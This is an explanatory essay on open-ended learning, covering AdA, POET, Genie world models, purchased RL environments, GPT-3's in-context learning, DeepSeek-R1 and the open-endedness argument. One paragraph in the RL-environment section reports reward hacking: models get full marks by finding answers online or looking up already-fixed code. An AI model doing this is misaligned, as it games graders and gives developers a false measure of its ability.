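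AdA's single-player version had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in the transformer. A version trained partly on two-player tasks had 533 million, which the team believed was the largest model anyone had trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. When trained from scratch, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. But when the larger transformer spent its first four billion steps imitating a small, already trained agent, it clearly outperformed the 23-million-parameter one.

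### How AdA compared with people

AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 tasks kept out of training, and the second trial brought the biggest gain. In its early trials, AdA seems to experiment, trying combinations of objects until it finds one that works or hits a dead end. In later trials it goes straight for the right objects.

The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and human players. Both improved from trial to trial, and AdA improved at least as fast as the people, especially early on. This comparison is the basis for the claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale.

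The claim is fair if limited to XLand. The comparison measures how fast AdA picks up a new variation on a kind of problem it has practiced extensively. Its 100 billion training steps would take more than a century at the simulator's normal speed. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, though the team also compared the curves after correcting for each group's best performance. AdA also failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never comes up in XLand's generated tasks.

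### Why both ran out

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on AdA, report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that novelty in AdA's behavior began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the network, and they think AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended with ten times the compute. Under their formal test, AdA was therefore open-ended only for a while.

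The figure of $10^{40}$ tasks mostly reflects how many ways there are to combine a small vocabulary, which makes the plateau less surprising. Every game uses the same sorts of objects, goals and rules, and no combination of them teaches an agent to read. AdA still generalized better after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, and larger networks gained more from the extra variety. These results fit the diagnosis by Hughes and colleagues, but they also mean that each extension only raises the limit without removing it.

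POET has a much lower limit on difficulty. Its terrain has a maximum stump height and gap width, so, as Wang and colleagues noted, the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty. The walker's fixed body also limits what it can jump. A follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), reported that the original had trouble balancing creativity against optimization.

In both cases, people defined the space of possible environments before the search started. The search could find things its designers had not thought of, such as the value of stumps for teaching posture, but it could not add a new kind of thing to learn.

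### Worlds made on request

World models could let researchers generate training environments without relying on a fixed list of obstacles. A world model is a network that learns to predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions taken within it, so it can stand in for a game engine. Google DeepMind (2024) presented its Genie 2 model partly as an answer to the shortage of rich training environments, which it called the traditional bottleneck for general agents with bodies. Genie 3 followed in 2025 and generates worlds at 24 frames per second while a user moves through them. *Genie 3*, the summary of a NeurIPS talk on the model, promises an "unlimited curriculum" for training agents.

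The newest version is from October 2026. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced better physics, more natural human movement and sound. Users can change the weather or add a character mid-scene by typing a request. At launch, only selected testers had access.

Google DeepMind has already trained an agent partly in such worlds. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays 3D games by issuing keyboard and mouse actions. According to InfoQ (2025), the team starts with a pretrained Gemini Flash-Lite model, one of Google's smaller language models, and finetunes it to act on images and instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) says that after learning from human demonstrations, SIMA 2 can improve in unfamiliar games through its own play, with feedback from a Gemini model, and that the recorded experience can then train the next version. This also worked in worlds Genie had just created. The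 Decoder notes that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks and has a short memory.

AdA started from random weights and learned only from XLand, whereas SIMA 2 starts with what Gemini learned from human data and adds to it by training in generated worlds. Using a pretrained model is the same concession Clune made after 2019.

Generated worlds still lack much of what made POET and AdA work, including the ability to stay consistent for long enough. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a Genie 4 scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice Genie 3's limit, although Genie 3's developers had already spoken of "minutes". Six of AdA's longer trials together take four minutes, and a hidden rule is worth discovering only if it still holds in the last trial.

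Scoring is harder. In XLand, a goal is a statement about the simulator's state, such as one object being near another, so the simulator can check with certainty whether it is true. A world model produces pictures, so another system has to judge from them whether the agent succeeded. SIMA 2 uses Gemini for this, and Gemini can be wrong. A generator that can make any world also needs a way to choose which one to make next, and the "unlimited curriculum" so far describes only the supply of worlds. POET made that choice with a score window, and AdA used regret.

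### The environments that frontier labs buy

Meanwhile, frontier developers have started to train language models in environments on a large scale. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs in early 2026 for a newsletter from Epoch AI. In this industry, an environment is the set of actions a model can take plus the setting that determines their effects, and a task is an instruction plus a grader that scores the result. For example, the environment might be a copy of a software project with some failing tests. The model's task is to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests. Other environments imitate a spreadsheet program, a booking site or a financial terminal.

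People make most of these decisions and produce much of the material. Environments are built by specialized startups, companies that used to sell human-labeled data, the labs' own teams and probably some of the software companies whose products the environments imitate. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the supplier Mercor describes recruiting software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers for the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and that of a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Investors have kept funding these startups. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, lists insiders at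 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the backers of one in July.

AI writes some of this, but nobody in Barber and Denain's account estimates how much, and those who mention it mostly complain. One lab researcher said that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website", meaning have an AI write it without much checking, and that this makes many environments useless. Another worried about how to make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". AI is more accepted in grading, where a language model often scores an answer against a written rubric. The interviews are nearly a year old, and Barber and Denain expected a lot to change within a year, so AI may well write a larger share now.

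Buyers judge a task's difficulty much as POET does, though with a different measure. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because the training method compares better and worse attempts at the same task. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model cannot do yet, since these become learnable as it improves, and discarding tasks once it passes about 70% of the time. The labs appear to have arrived at this approach for practical reasons, which lends some support to the idea behind the 2019 system.

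A script could easily apply such thresholds, which would give a lab an automatic curriculum much like AdA's, choosing from environments that people had written. Barber and Denain do not establish whether labs do this by script or by hand, but they do describe people choosing the subjects. Coding and math came first because their answers are easy to check. Office work, such as filing expense reports, was growing because, in one founder's words, labs care about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". So Clune was right that environments would become a main ingredient of more capable AI, and frontier labs now use them. But public accounts of how these models are made do not describe software that invents the next environment in response to what the learner can now do, which is the part of Clune's pillar that would make it a search.

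Cheating is a large part of why building environments is hard to automate. POET's walkers could exploit their reward only by standing still, which earned them a low score. A language model can get full marks by finding the answer online or looking up a later version of the project where the bug is already fixed, and training then reinforces the trick. The interviewees named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

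Cost is another reason to put the quality of tasks ahead of their number. Mechanize, a company that builds environments and so has an interest in the answer, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on. If that is right, training on a faulty task that an AI wrote for free can waste more money than it costs to buy a good task, even at the top of the usual price range.

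## GPT-3: learning to learn without a search over learners

POET and AdA each needed an automated process to keep choosing new challenges for the learner. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had no such process. OpenAI trained one network to predict the next token in a fixed collection of text, and the trained network could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input. This is the strongest challenge to the idea that advanced AI needs a search over learners, because the ability to learn came from training that developers wanted to do anyway.

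### Pretraining as the outer loop

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe a network with 175 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. They tested it on a task by giving it worked examples, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new question, without changing the weights.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes GPT-3's training as meta-learning, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. The inner loop runs while the network reads a single sequence. Predicting text can train this inner loop because ordinary documents often repeat a small task several times. For example, a web page might list French words with their English meanings. A network that works out from the first few lines that it is reading a glossary will predict the tenth line better than a network that doesn't. Each update therefore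 slightly strengthens whatever in the weights helped the network recognize the task, even though the loss doesn't explicitly reward learning to learn.

GPT-3's in-context learning fits the broad definition of meta-learning, but it didn't come from an explicit outer-loop search. Gradient descent changed the weights of one network based only on how well it predicted text. OpenAI trained eight sizes of model to study the effect of size, and didn't use the best ones to produce new models. In-context learning reached the frontier, since GPT-3 was a frontier model and its successors also have this ability.

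### What the examples added

TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory. Brown and colleagues report the following accuracies (in percent) for four of the eight sizes:

| Weights | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

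Examples helped at every size, and the largest model beat systems finetuned for the task. But most of the improvement down the table comes from larger models having stored more trivia. The examples don't contain the answer to the new question, so they mainly show what kind of answer to give. That may be why they added 16 points at 13 billion weights and only 7 at 175 billion, where the model needed less help with that.

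Another test in the same paper better isolates the ability to use examples. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, and the examples show that the answer must be exactly one word. Adding the examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%.

Brown and colleagues were cautious about whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognizes tasks from its training. They point out that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a handful of examples can't teach French. Unscrambling letters, or using a made-up word after reading its definition, looks more like learning on the spot.

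### How a network with fixed weights can learn

To find out whether a transformer can really learn from its input, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, dropped language altogether. They trained a small transformer on lists of numbers. Each list came from a freshly drawn linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $x$ and $w$ have 20 components, and showed inputs paired with outputs. The network had to predict each output from the pairs before it:

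$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(f(x_{i+1}) - M_\theta\big(x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_i, f(x_i), x_{i+1}\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $k$ is the number of examples, and the average is over random functions and inputs. The network's single pass over the list replaces the separate inner optimization in the general formula for meta-learning, and gradient descent on $\theta$ makes that pass better at learning from the examples.

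Given 40 input-output pairs from a function that was not in its training data, the trained network had an error of 0.0006. Least squares, the standard statistical method, has an error of exactly zero. Memorization can't explain the network's low error, because even the closest of the 32 million functions it was trained on would have given an error of about 0.2.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism. Take a linear model whose weights start at zero, and apply one step of gradient descent on $N$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with learning rate $\eta$. Its prediction for a new input is then

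$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

This is almost what an attention layer computes. Attention compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the values stored with the earlier inputs, weighted by how well each one matches. If the stored values are the outputs $y_i$, a simplified form of attention performs the gradient step exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that do this, then trained a one-layer network on regression problems and found that it learned an equivalent solution. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. The researchers expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

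Even for regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use in context. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that trained networks match gradient descent, ridge regression or least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error.

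The bigger problem is that these networks were trained only on regression. They show what a transformer can do, but it may learn something different from web text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) examined LLaMA-7B, a real language model. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but the order of examples in LLaMA's input made a large difference. The hand-built weights would also need more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are nowhere near that. Finetuning the model on the same few examples, instead of putting them in its input, usually gave worse results and different predictions. This is good evidence against a literal equivalence, though in-context learning could still loosely resemble gradient descent.

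Work from 2026 has moved toward studying when a network learns a new task from its input and when it only recognizes one from training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of symbols in which a table of probabilities determines what follows each symbol. With few tables in the training data, the network stored them all in its weights and used the input to identify which one applied. With many tables, it learned to count what had followed the current symbol earlier in the input, which also works for tables it has never seen. With an intermediate number, it learned this general method first, then switched to memorization as training continued.

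The same architecture can do both things Brown and colleagues had in mind, and the variety of its training data largely determines which it does. Both probably happen in large language models, but a model with two layers and ten symbols is far simpler than GPT-3. The 2026 survey *Beyond the Black Box* still treats the mechanism as an open question.

### Reinforcement learning as a second case

DeepSeek provided another example of ordinary training producing flexible behavior. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, took a pretrained model, skipped the usual finetuning on human examples, and gave it problems with checkable answers. They rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format and did not score the reasoning before the answer.

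During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" when reconsidering a step suddenly rose. Its answers were also hard to read and mixed languages, so the team built the released model, DeepSeek-R1, with several further stages of finetuning and reinforcement learning.

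Reinforcement learning does a kind of search over answers rather than learners, since a single model makes many attempts and a checker picks out the good ones. The trained network can try an approach, detect that it fails and switch to another, all within one input and with its weights fixed. In that sense reinforcement learning trains the inner loop too.

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or draws out old ones is still in dispute. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once. Reinforcement learning had mostly made good answers more likely. Longer training added a modest amount of real reasoning ability.

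*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A model learns nothing from problems it always fails, so the hardest ones need outside help, such as a curriculum. Buyers of training environments want a pass rate above zero for the same reason. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports a rough consensus that new behavior can appear near the edge of what the model can already do. As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as open. Results from a 1.5-billion-weight model on school arithmetic can't settle it for frontier models.

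It hardly matters to the case against search whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only draws out ones that pretraining had already produced, because either way gradient training on one network can produce them.

### Why search might not be worth its cost

Suppose a lab has a hundred times the compute it used for its last training run. It could train a hundred different learners and keep the best one, or use all the compute for one much larger run. In 2020 the result of the larger run was fairly predictable. Brown and colleagues found that prediction error kept falling along a smooth curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with little or no departure from the earlier trend. Larger models were also usually better at learning in context. No comparable curve existed for a search over learners, and a hundred trials is a very small search.

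Byrnes's point about feedback applies here too, since a search gets roughly one score per learner while pretraining corrects the network at every token. The search also has to find a better learner than the one text prediction produces as a by-product.

This is a serious problem for the replacement claim, and probably the main reason labs didn't take Clune's route. It weakens the component and research claims much less, because they don't require a search over whole frontier-sized learners. A search that finds a better training rule, as the DiscoRL search did, is more useful when the rule is used in larger runs.

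The argument holds only if the kind of learning that GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1 do is enough, or nearly enough, for advanced AI. Most of the replies dispute that.

### The text already holds the results of a search

People wrote GPT-3's training data, which includes textbooks, worked examples, arguments and corrections. These exist because generations of people invented problems and passed on the ones worth teaching. Clune's environment pillar was supposed to automate that work. GPT-3 didn't need an automated search partly because people had already done a very long one.

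Gibson and colleagues' networks learned a general procedure only when the training data were varied enough, and AdA likewise generalized better with a larger pool of tasks. GPT-3 plausibly learned to learn because human writing is so varied. DeepSeek-R1-Zero relied less on people, since nobody showed it how to reason, but it began as a model pretrained on human text and practiced on questions with known answers.

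This only partly answers the argument about cost, however, because the text already exists and a lab choosing its next project has no reason to recreate it from nothing. The reply matters if models exhaust what they can learn from the text. Brown and colleagues thought that pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and suggested adding reinforcement learning, which labs have since done. Hughes and colleagues argue more generally that learning from a fixed dataset must eventually stop producing anything new.

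### People still chose the design

OpenAI's staff reused the architecture of the previous model, GPT-2, with a change to the attention pattern. They also decided how often to train the network on each source. They trained it on the average Wikipedia page more than three times and on less than half of the filtered web crawl, because they judged Wikipedia to be the better source. At DeepSeek, people chose the questions, the checker and the reward.

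That keeps GPT-3 from counting as an AI-generating algorithm, but it is a weak objection to the argument that human design plus scale is enough. Some of the choices also seem to have mattered little. OpenAI chose the number of layers and their width mainly to run efficiently on its chips, since earlier work suggested that prediction error was not very sensitive to them within a broad range. A search over those settings would have gained little, and data and rewards look like better things to search over.

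### The learning doesn't last

What a model learns in context is lost when the context ends. If you teach it a new word in one conversation, it won't know the word in the next, unless something outside the network saves a note and pastes it back in. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues compare this to long-term memory loss. Byrnes makes a similar complaint, that such a network can't keep adding to its knowledge without further training. Many researchers now suspect that continual learning, in which a model keeps accumulating knowledge after release, is the main thing these models lack.

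The obvious remedy is to keep updating the weights while people use the model, but each update can damage what earlier ones stored. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests for this by training a model on 20 facts, one after another, and asking questions that depend on the facts without stating them. An update rule passes if the model can still use the first fact after learning the twentieth. For comparison, the researchers give the original model the relevant fact in its prompt. Updating the weights is only worthwhile if it has some advantage over this easy alternative.

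*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the main options on a stream of changing tasks. Methods that only rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, though noisy rewards could disrupt it. The paper concludes that some kinds of change require new weights, while others need only better scaffolding.

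In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates an agent's weights during deployment. A deployed agent usually meets each situation only once, so the system stores the agent's experiences and trains on them repeatedly in the background. On an adversarial task, the updated agent forgot less than one that relied on in-context learning, and transferred more of what it learned to new situations. Replaying the stored experiences was critical to learning from so little data. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single task.

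Besides forgetting, there is a practical obstacle to updating a released model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that the model's safety tests, benchmark results and approvals all refer to one particular set of weights, and no longer strictly apply if those weights change. The paper considers this a bigger drawback than the computing time, and proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file.

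So the gap raised in the reply is real, and 2026 research has begun to narrow it with methods designed by people. It is still unclear whether a search over learners would do better, but there is one reason to think it might. Pretraining makes networks good at adapting within a sequence because quick adaptation lowers the loss. The loss doesn't favor networks that are good at storing what they learn in their own weights, because a fixed, human-written rule makes all the weight changes. Scale therefore gives no reason to expect this skill to emerge as a by-product, as in-context learning did.

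An outer loop could select for retention directly by scoring update rules on how much old learning survives. Clune's group did something like this when its networks learned 600 tasks in sequence, though those networks were tiny. A lab might also get around the problem by using reinforcement learning to reward a model for keeping notes that help it in later sessions. That would be ordinary gradient training, with no search over learners.

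## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

GPT-3 learned to learn without any search over learners. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that this kind of training will still fall short of artificial superhuman intelligence, which they define as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match. They claim that such a system must be open-ended, and that a model trained on a fixed body of data is not. If they are right, frontier labs will need open-endedness to build one, however well pretraining has worked so far.

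### Two conditions on an observer

The argument depends on a formal definition. An observer watches a system that produces one thing after another, such as aircraft designs, Go strategies or scientific papers. Hughes and colleagues call these things artifacts. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later one, number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong she is. The system shows novelty if

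$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that if we freeze what the observer knows at time $t$, then however far ahead she looks, there is something further on that she would predict even less well. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

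Here we pick one artifact and let the observer see more of the earlier ones before she predicts it. Each additional artifact she sees must improve her prediction. A system is open-ended for her if it meets both conditions.

The simple loss $\ell(t,T) = T - t$ satisfies both novelty and learnability. An observer who has seen two artifacts has an error of $\ell(2,5) = 3$ on the fifth and $\ell(2,9) = 7$ on the ninth, and her error keeps growing the further ahead she predicts, so novelty holds. Her error on any given future artifact falls as she sees more of the sequence. On the ninth, for example, it drops from 7 to $\ell(4,9) = 5$ once she has seen four artifacts, so learnability holds too.

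A screen of random noise fails the novelty condition. The observer gradually learns how often a pixel is bright, which helps her predictions a little, but later frames never become harder to predict than earlier ones. A screen that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition. Each switch may surprise her, but she learns nothing from the old channels about the next one, so seeing more of them doesn't improve her predictions.

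The definition also admits some dull systems. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right with each flip of a coin, and the observer scores herself by the squared distance between her guess and the marker's true position. After $t$ flips, her best guess for the marker's position after flip $T$ is its current position, and her expected error is $T - t$, the number of flips still to come. So the marker passes both tests, although nobody would say it makes discoveries. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing which parts of an artifact to predict, and require only that she fix her loss before she knows anything about the system. An observer who cares about discoveries would therefore need a loss that measures them, and nobody has written one down.

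Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse cannot learn anything from a series of aircraft designs. A student of aerospace engineering may find them new and instructive, while an alien who knows far more than any engineer could follow them all without being surprised. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, would never surprise someone who already knew perfect play. Its moves would surprise an average human player early on, but at some point the player could no longer learn anything from them.

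Finally, Hughes and colleagues count a system as open-ended even if it stays so only up to some time horizon. This lets them include AdA and POET, although neither could have stayed open-ended indefinitely.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out as steps, their case is roughly this:

1. A superhuman intelligence does better than any person at a wide range of tasks, including the discovery of new knowledge.
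2. A system that keeps making discoveries produces results that are new to people and that people can learn from, so it is open-ended for a human observer.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be endlessly novel, because an observer could eventually learn every pattern the dataset contains.
4. So a superhuman intelligence has to generate its own experience and keep adapting to what it finds.

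The claim about discovery is the safest, because a system that was worse than people at science would not be superhuman in any broad sense. But a system could be better at science than any person without making new discoveries forever. Read strictly, the novelty condition requires that something less predictable always lies ahead, and nobody has shown that even human science meets this condition. A defender can set a finite time horizon and require only that the system stay novel for a very long time.

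That repair creates a problem for the claim about fixed datasets. Hughes and colleagues say that a pretrained model is not open-ended for any observer who can model its training data, but no person can model trillions of words. They acknowledge that a human who read through Wikipedia in a sensible order would find it open-ended until her memory filled up, and that pretrained models may look open-ended to people for the same reason. They therefore use a human observer for the superhuman system and a far more capable one for the pretrained model. If the observer were human in both cases, a model trained on a fixed dataset could count as open-ended for longer than a human lifetime.

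They reply by narrowing the subject. Within a single field, a person can learn most of what the model knows and then see that it can't go further. Their evidence in 2024 was that language models did badly at tasks that require planning. This was reasonable evidence then, but it was about the models of that time and does not follow from the definition.

Hughes and colleagues note that a system whose results became too complex for people to understand would stop being open-ended to human observers, because they could no longer learn from it, even if it were still making discoveries very quickly. A superhuman intelligence could therefore fail their test because it was so far ahead of people. They respond that we should build systems that help human observers keep understanding them, for both safety and usefulness. That is good advice, but it turns part of the premise from a claim about what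 superhuman AI must be into a claim about what it ought to be.

One objection to the premise about fixed data is that developers retrain their models on new data, including conversations with the previous model and text about more recent events. Hughes and colleagues accept this but say it supports their argument, because retraining adds a crude form of open-endedness from outside. They say some finite dataset would in principle be enough to train a superhuman intelligence, because the data such a system had trained on by the end would be that dataset. But they doubt that anyone could collect it in advance at reasonable cost. People rarely record how they arrived at an invention, including all the failed attempts, and a model would need a great many such records to learn how to make discoveries.

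This version is much more plausible than the strict one, but it is a claim about efficiency, which a proof from definitions cannot settle.

Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in their argument. Their comparison with the noisy screen assumes that a model only produces more data like its training data. But a model also responds to its context, and they agree that someone could use that context to recombine ideas in an open-ended way, given "some external measure of validity". Suppose a model with frozen weights writes a thousand attempts at a proof, a checker rejects the 999 that are wrong, and the correct one goes into the context for the next problem. Each attempt may look like the training data, but the sequence of correct proofs need not, because the checker has added information that was never in the text.

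### Why aiming straight at a goal might fail

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who invented novelty search, make a different argument for open-endedness that doesn't use the formal definition. In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that a direct measure of progress toward an ambitious goal usually misleads the search, because the necessary earlier steps, which they call stepping stones, tend not to resemble the goal. Vacuum tubes were a stepping stone to the computer, but their developers were not trying to build computers, and a committee in 1850 that funded only research resembling computers would not have paid for them.

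Lehman and Stanley's standard experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. A search that favors robots ending up closest to the exit in a straight line fills up with robots stuck in a dead end near the exit, because getting out means first moving away. Novelty search instead favors robots that end up somewhere new. On the harder maze it reached the exit in nearly every run, while the distance-based search rarely did. Clune drew on the same idea in preferring an open-ended process for producing general intelligence, and POET's walker, which learned to stand up because of stumps, is a good example of the idea.

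If Stanley and Lehman are right, a laboratory that scores every candidate by how intelligent it seems will also get stuck, and should instead collect stepping stones for their own sake.

A search that keeps finding new places in a maze will eventually reach the exit, because there are only so many places to go. The space of possible learning algorithms has no such limit, and almost all of them are useless. Hughes and colleagues raise a similar worry about mathematics and biology, where an open-ended system might produce mostly obscure theorems or useless proteins. Such a system needs some sense of what is interesting, and they propose to get it from a pretrained model, which has learned what people find interesting. This is probably the best idea available, but it makes open-ended search depend on pretraining, the method it was supposed to go beyond.

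The historical examples were chosen with hindsight. Anyone can trace the computer back to the vacuum tube, because the computer exists. Nobody keeps a list of the curiosities people pursued for their own sake that led to nothing useful, so the examples don't show how often such pursuits succeed.

The best counterexample is pretraining. For years, developers trained models to reduce one number, the error in predicting the next token, and the models also gained the ability to translate, program and learn in context. Stanley and Lehman could answer that this supports their view, since those abilities were by-products of aiming at something else. They could also point to the long human search behind the training text. Both answers are fair, but they leave a laboratory with little reason to give up objectives. An objective works very well if it is easy to improve and improving it also produces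 many other abilities, though such objectives are difficult to find.

### Who builds the open-ended system

Even if superhuman AI must be open-ended, it does not follow that a search over learners will produce it. The definition of open-endedness applies to the sequence of artifacts a system makes and does not restrict how the system was built.

Hughes and colleagues' leading example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. They count it as open-ended for human players because its successive versions kept finding strategies that were new to experts, and experts improved by studying them. People designed AlphaGo's network, training rule and self-play, and no outer loop generated variants of the learner and kept the best ones. The new strategies all came from the inner loop, in which one hand-designed learner practiced against itself.

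The same is true of the four routes they recommend: reinforcement learning, self-improvement through a model's own feedback, automatic generation of tasks, and evolutionary algorithms. Only the last is a search by variation and selection, and their examples of it evolve prompts, reward functions and mathematical programs. Task generation comes closest to one of Clune's pillars, but it changes what a learner practices on and can leave the learner as people designed it. A developer could accept the whole necessity argument, add better reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, and never run a search over learners.

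The replacement claim therefore also requires that hand-designed learners will stop producing new results before reaching superhuman intelligence, and that learners found by search will not. Hughes and colleagues give no argument for this. They say only that foundation models are the missing ingredient and that few steps may remain, which if anything suggests that people will complete those steps themselves.

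### The forecast about scaling

Hughes and colleagues believed that improvement from scaling alone on passive data, meaning data the model did nothing to bring about, "will soon plateau", which is a forecast that can be checked.

A year later, Silver and Sutton (2025) went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing that progress driven solely by human data was already slowing. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is the computer scientist whose argument about scalable methods Clune had relied on. They think most of the human data that could still improve a strong model has been used up or soon will be. They also think a fixed method of generating synthetic data will not replace it for long, because a stronger agent will outgrow the method. In their view, an agent therefore has to learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

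Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, with feedback from a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from long streams of experience, so that what they learn one month still affects what they do months later. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as a heart rate or an exam result, because human raters who judge advice before anyone has followed it cannot reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize. They point out that an agent trained on the best human reasoning of a thousand years ago would explain physics in theological terms, and that reading more from the period would not correct it.

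Silver and Sutton agree with Hughes and colleagues that static human data will not be enough, but disagree with Stanley and Lehman about objectives. They cite an argument that a single reward may produce broad intelligence if an agent pursues it well enough in a rich environment, where even a simple goal can require many skills. If so, nobody has to collect stepping stones for their own sake, because the agent will have to find them to earn the reward. The failure of direct training on POET's courses is evidence against this argument. AlphaProof is some evidence for it, although it started from human proofs and had many problems to practice on.

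Their proposal includes almost no search over learners. They suggest that a system could adjust its own reward function according to how satisfied its user is, with the user's feedback as the upper level of a two-level optimization. This is an outer loop, but it changes only the reward. For the rest, they think current technology is enough "with appropriately chosen algorithms", which they expect the AI community to choose.

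Neither forecast of a slowdown has had a clean test, because developers did not rely on passive data alone. They kept making pretraining larger, and by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra's training text is over thirty times as long as GPT-3's. But they also added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and let models act as agents that run code and observe the results. Overall progress has not leveled off. That is compatible with the forecasts, which were about scaling by itself, but it is also possible that passive scaling could still have produced large gains and reinforcement learning was the cheaper way to improve. Only a developer that had tried both separately at frontier scale could tell which explanation is right.

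### The proofs of 2026

Mathematical results from late 2026 are a better test of the underlying idea, because a new proof of a famous conjecture cannot be in the training data. People had also expected such discoveries to stay out of reach for years.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

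Three days later, Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Roughly, this means that some polynomials with short definitions cannot be computed with any reasonable number of additions and multiplications. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

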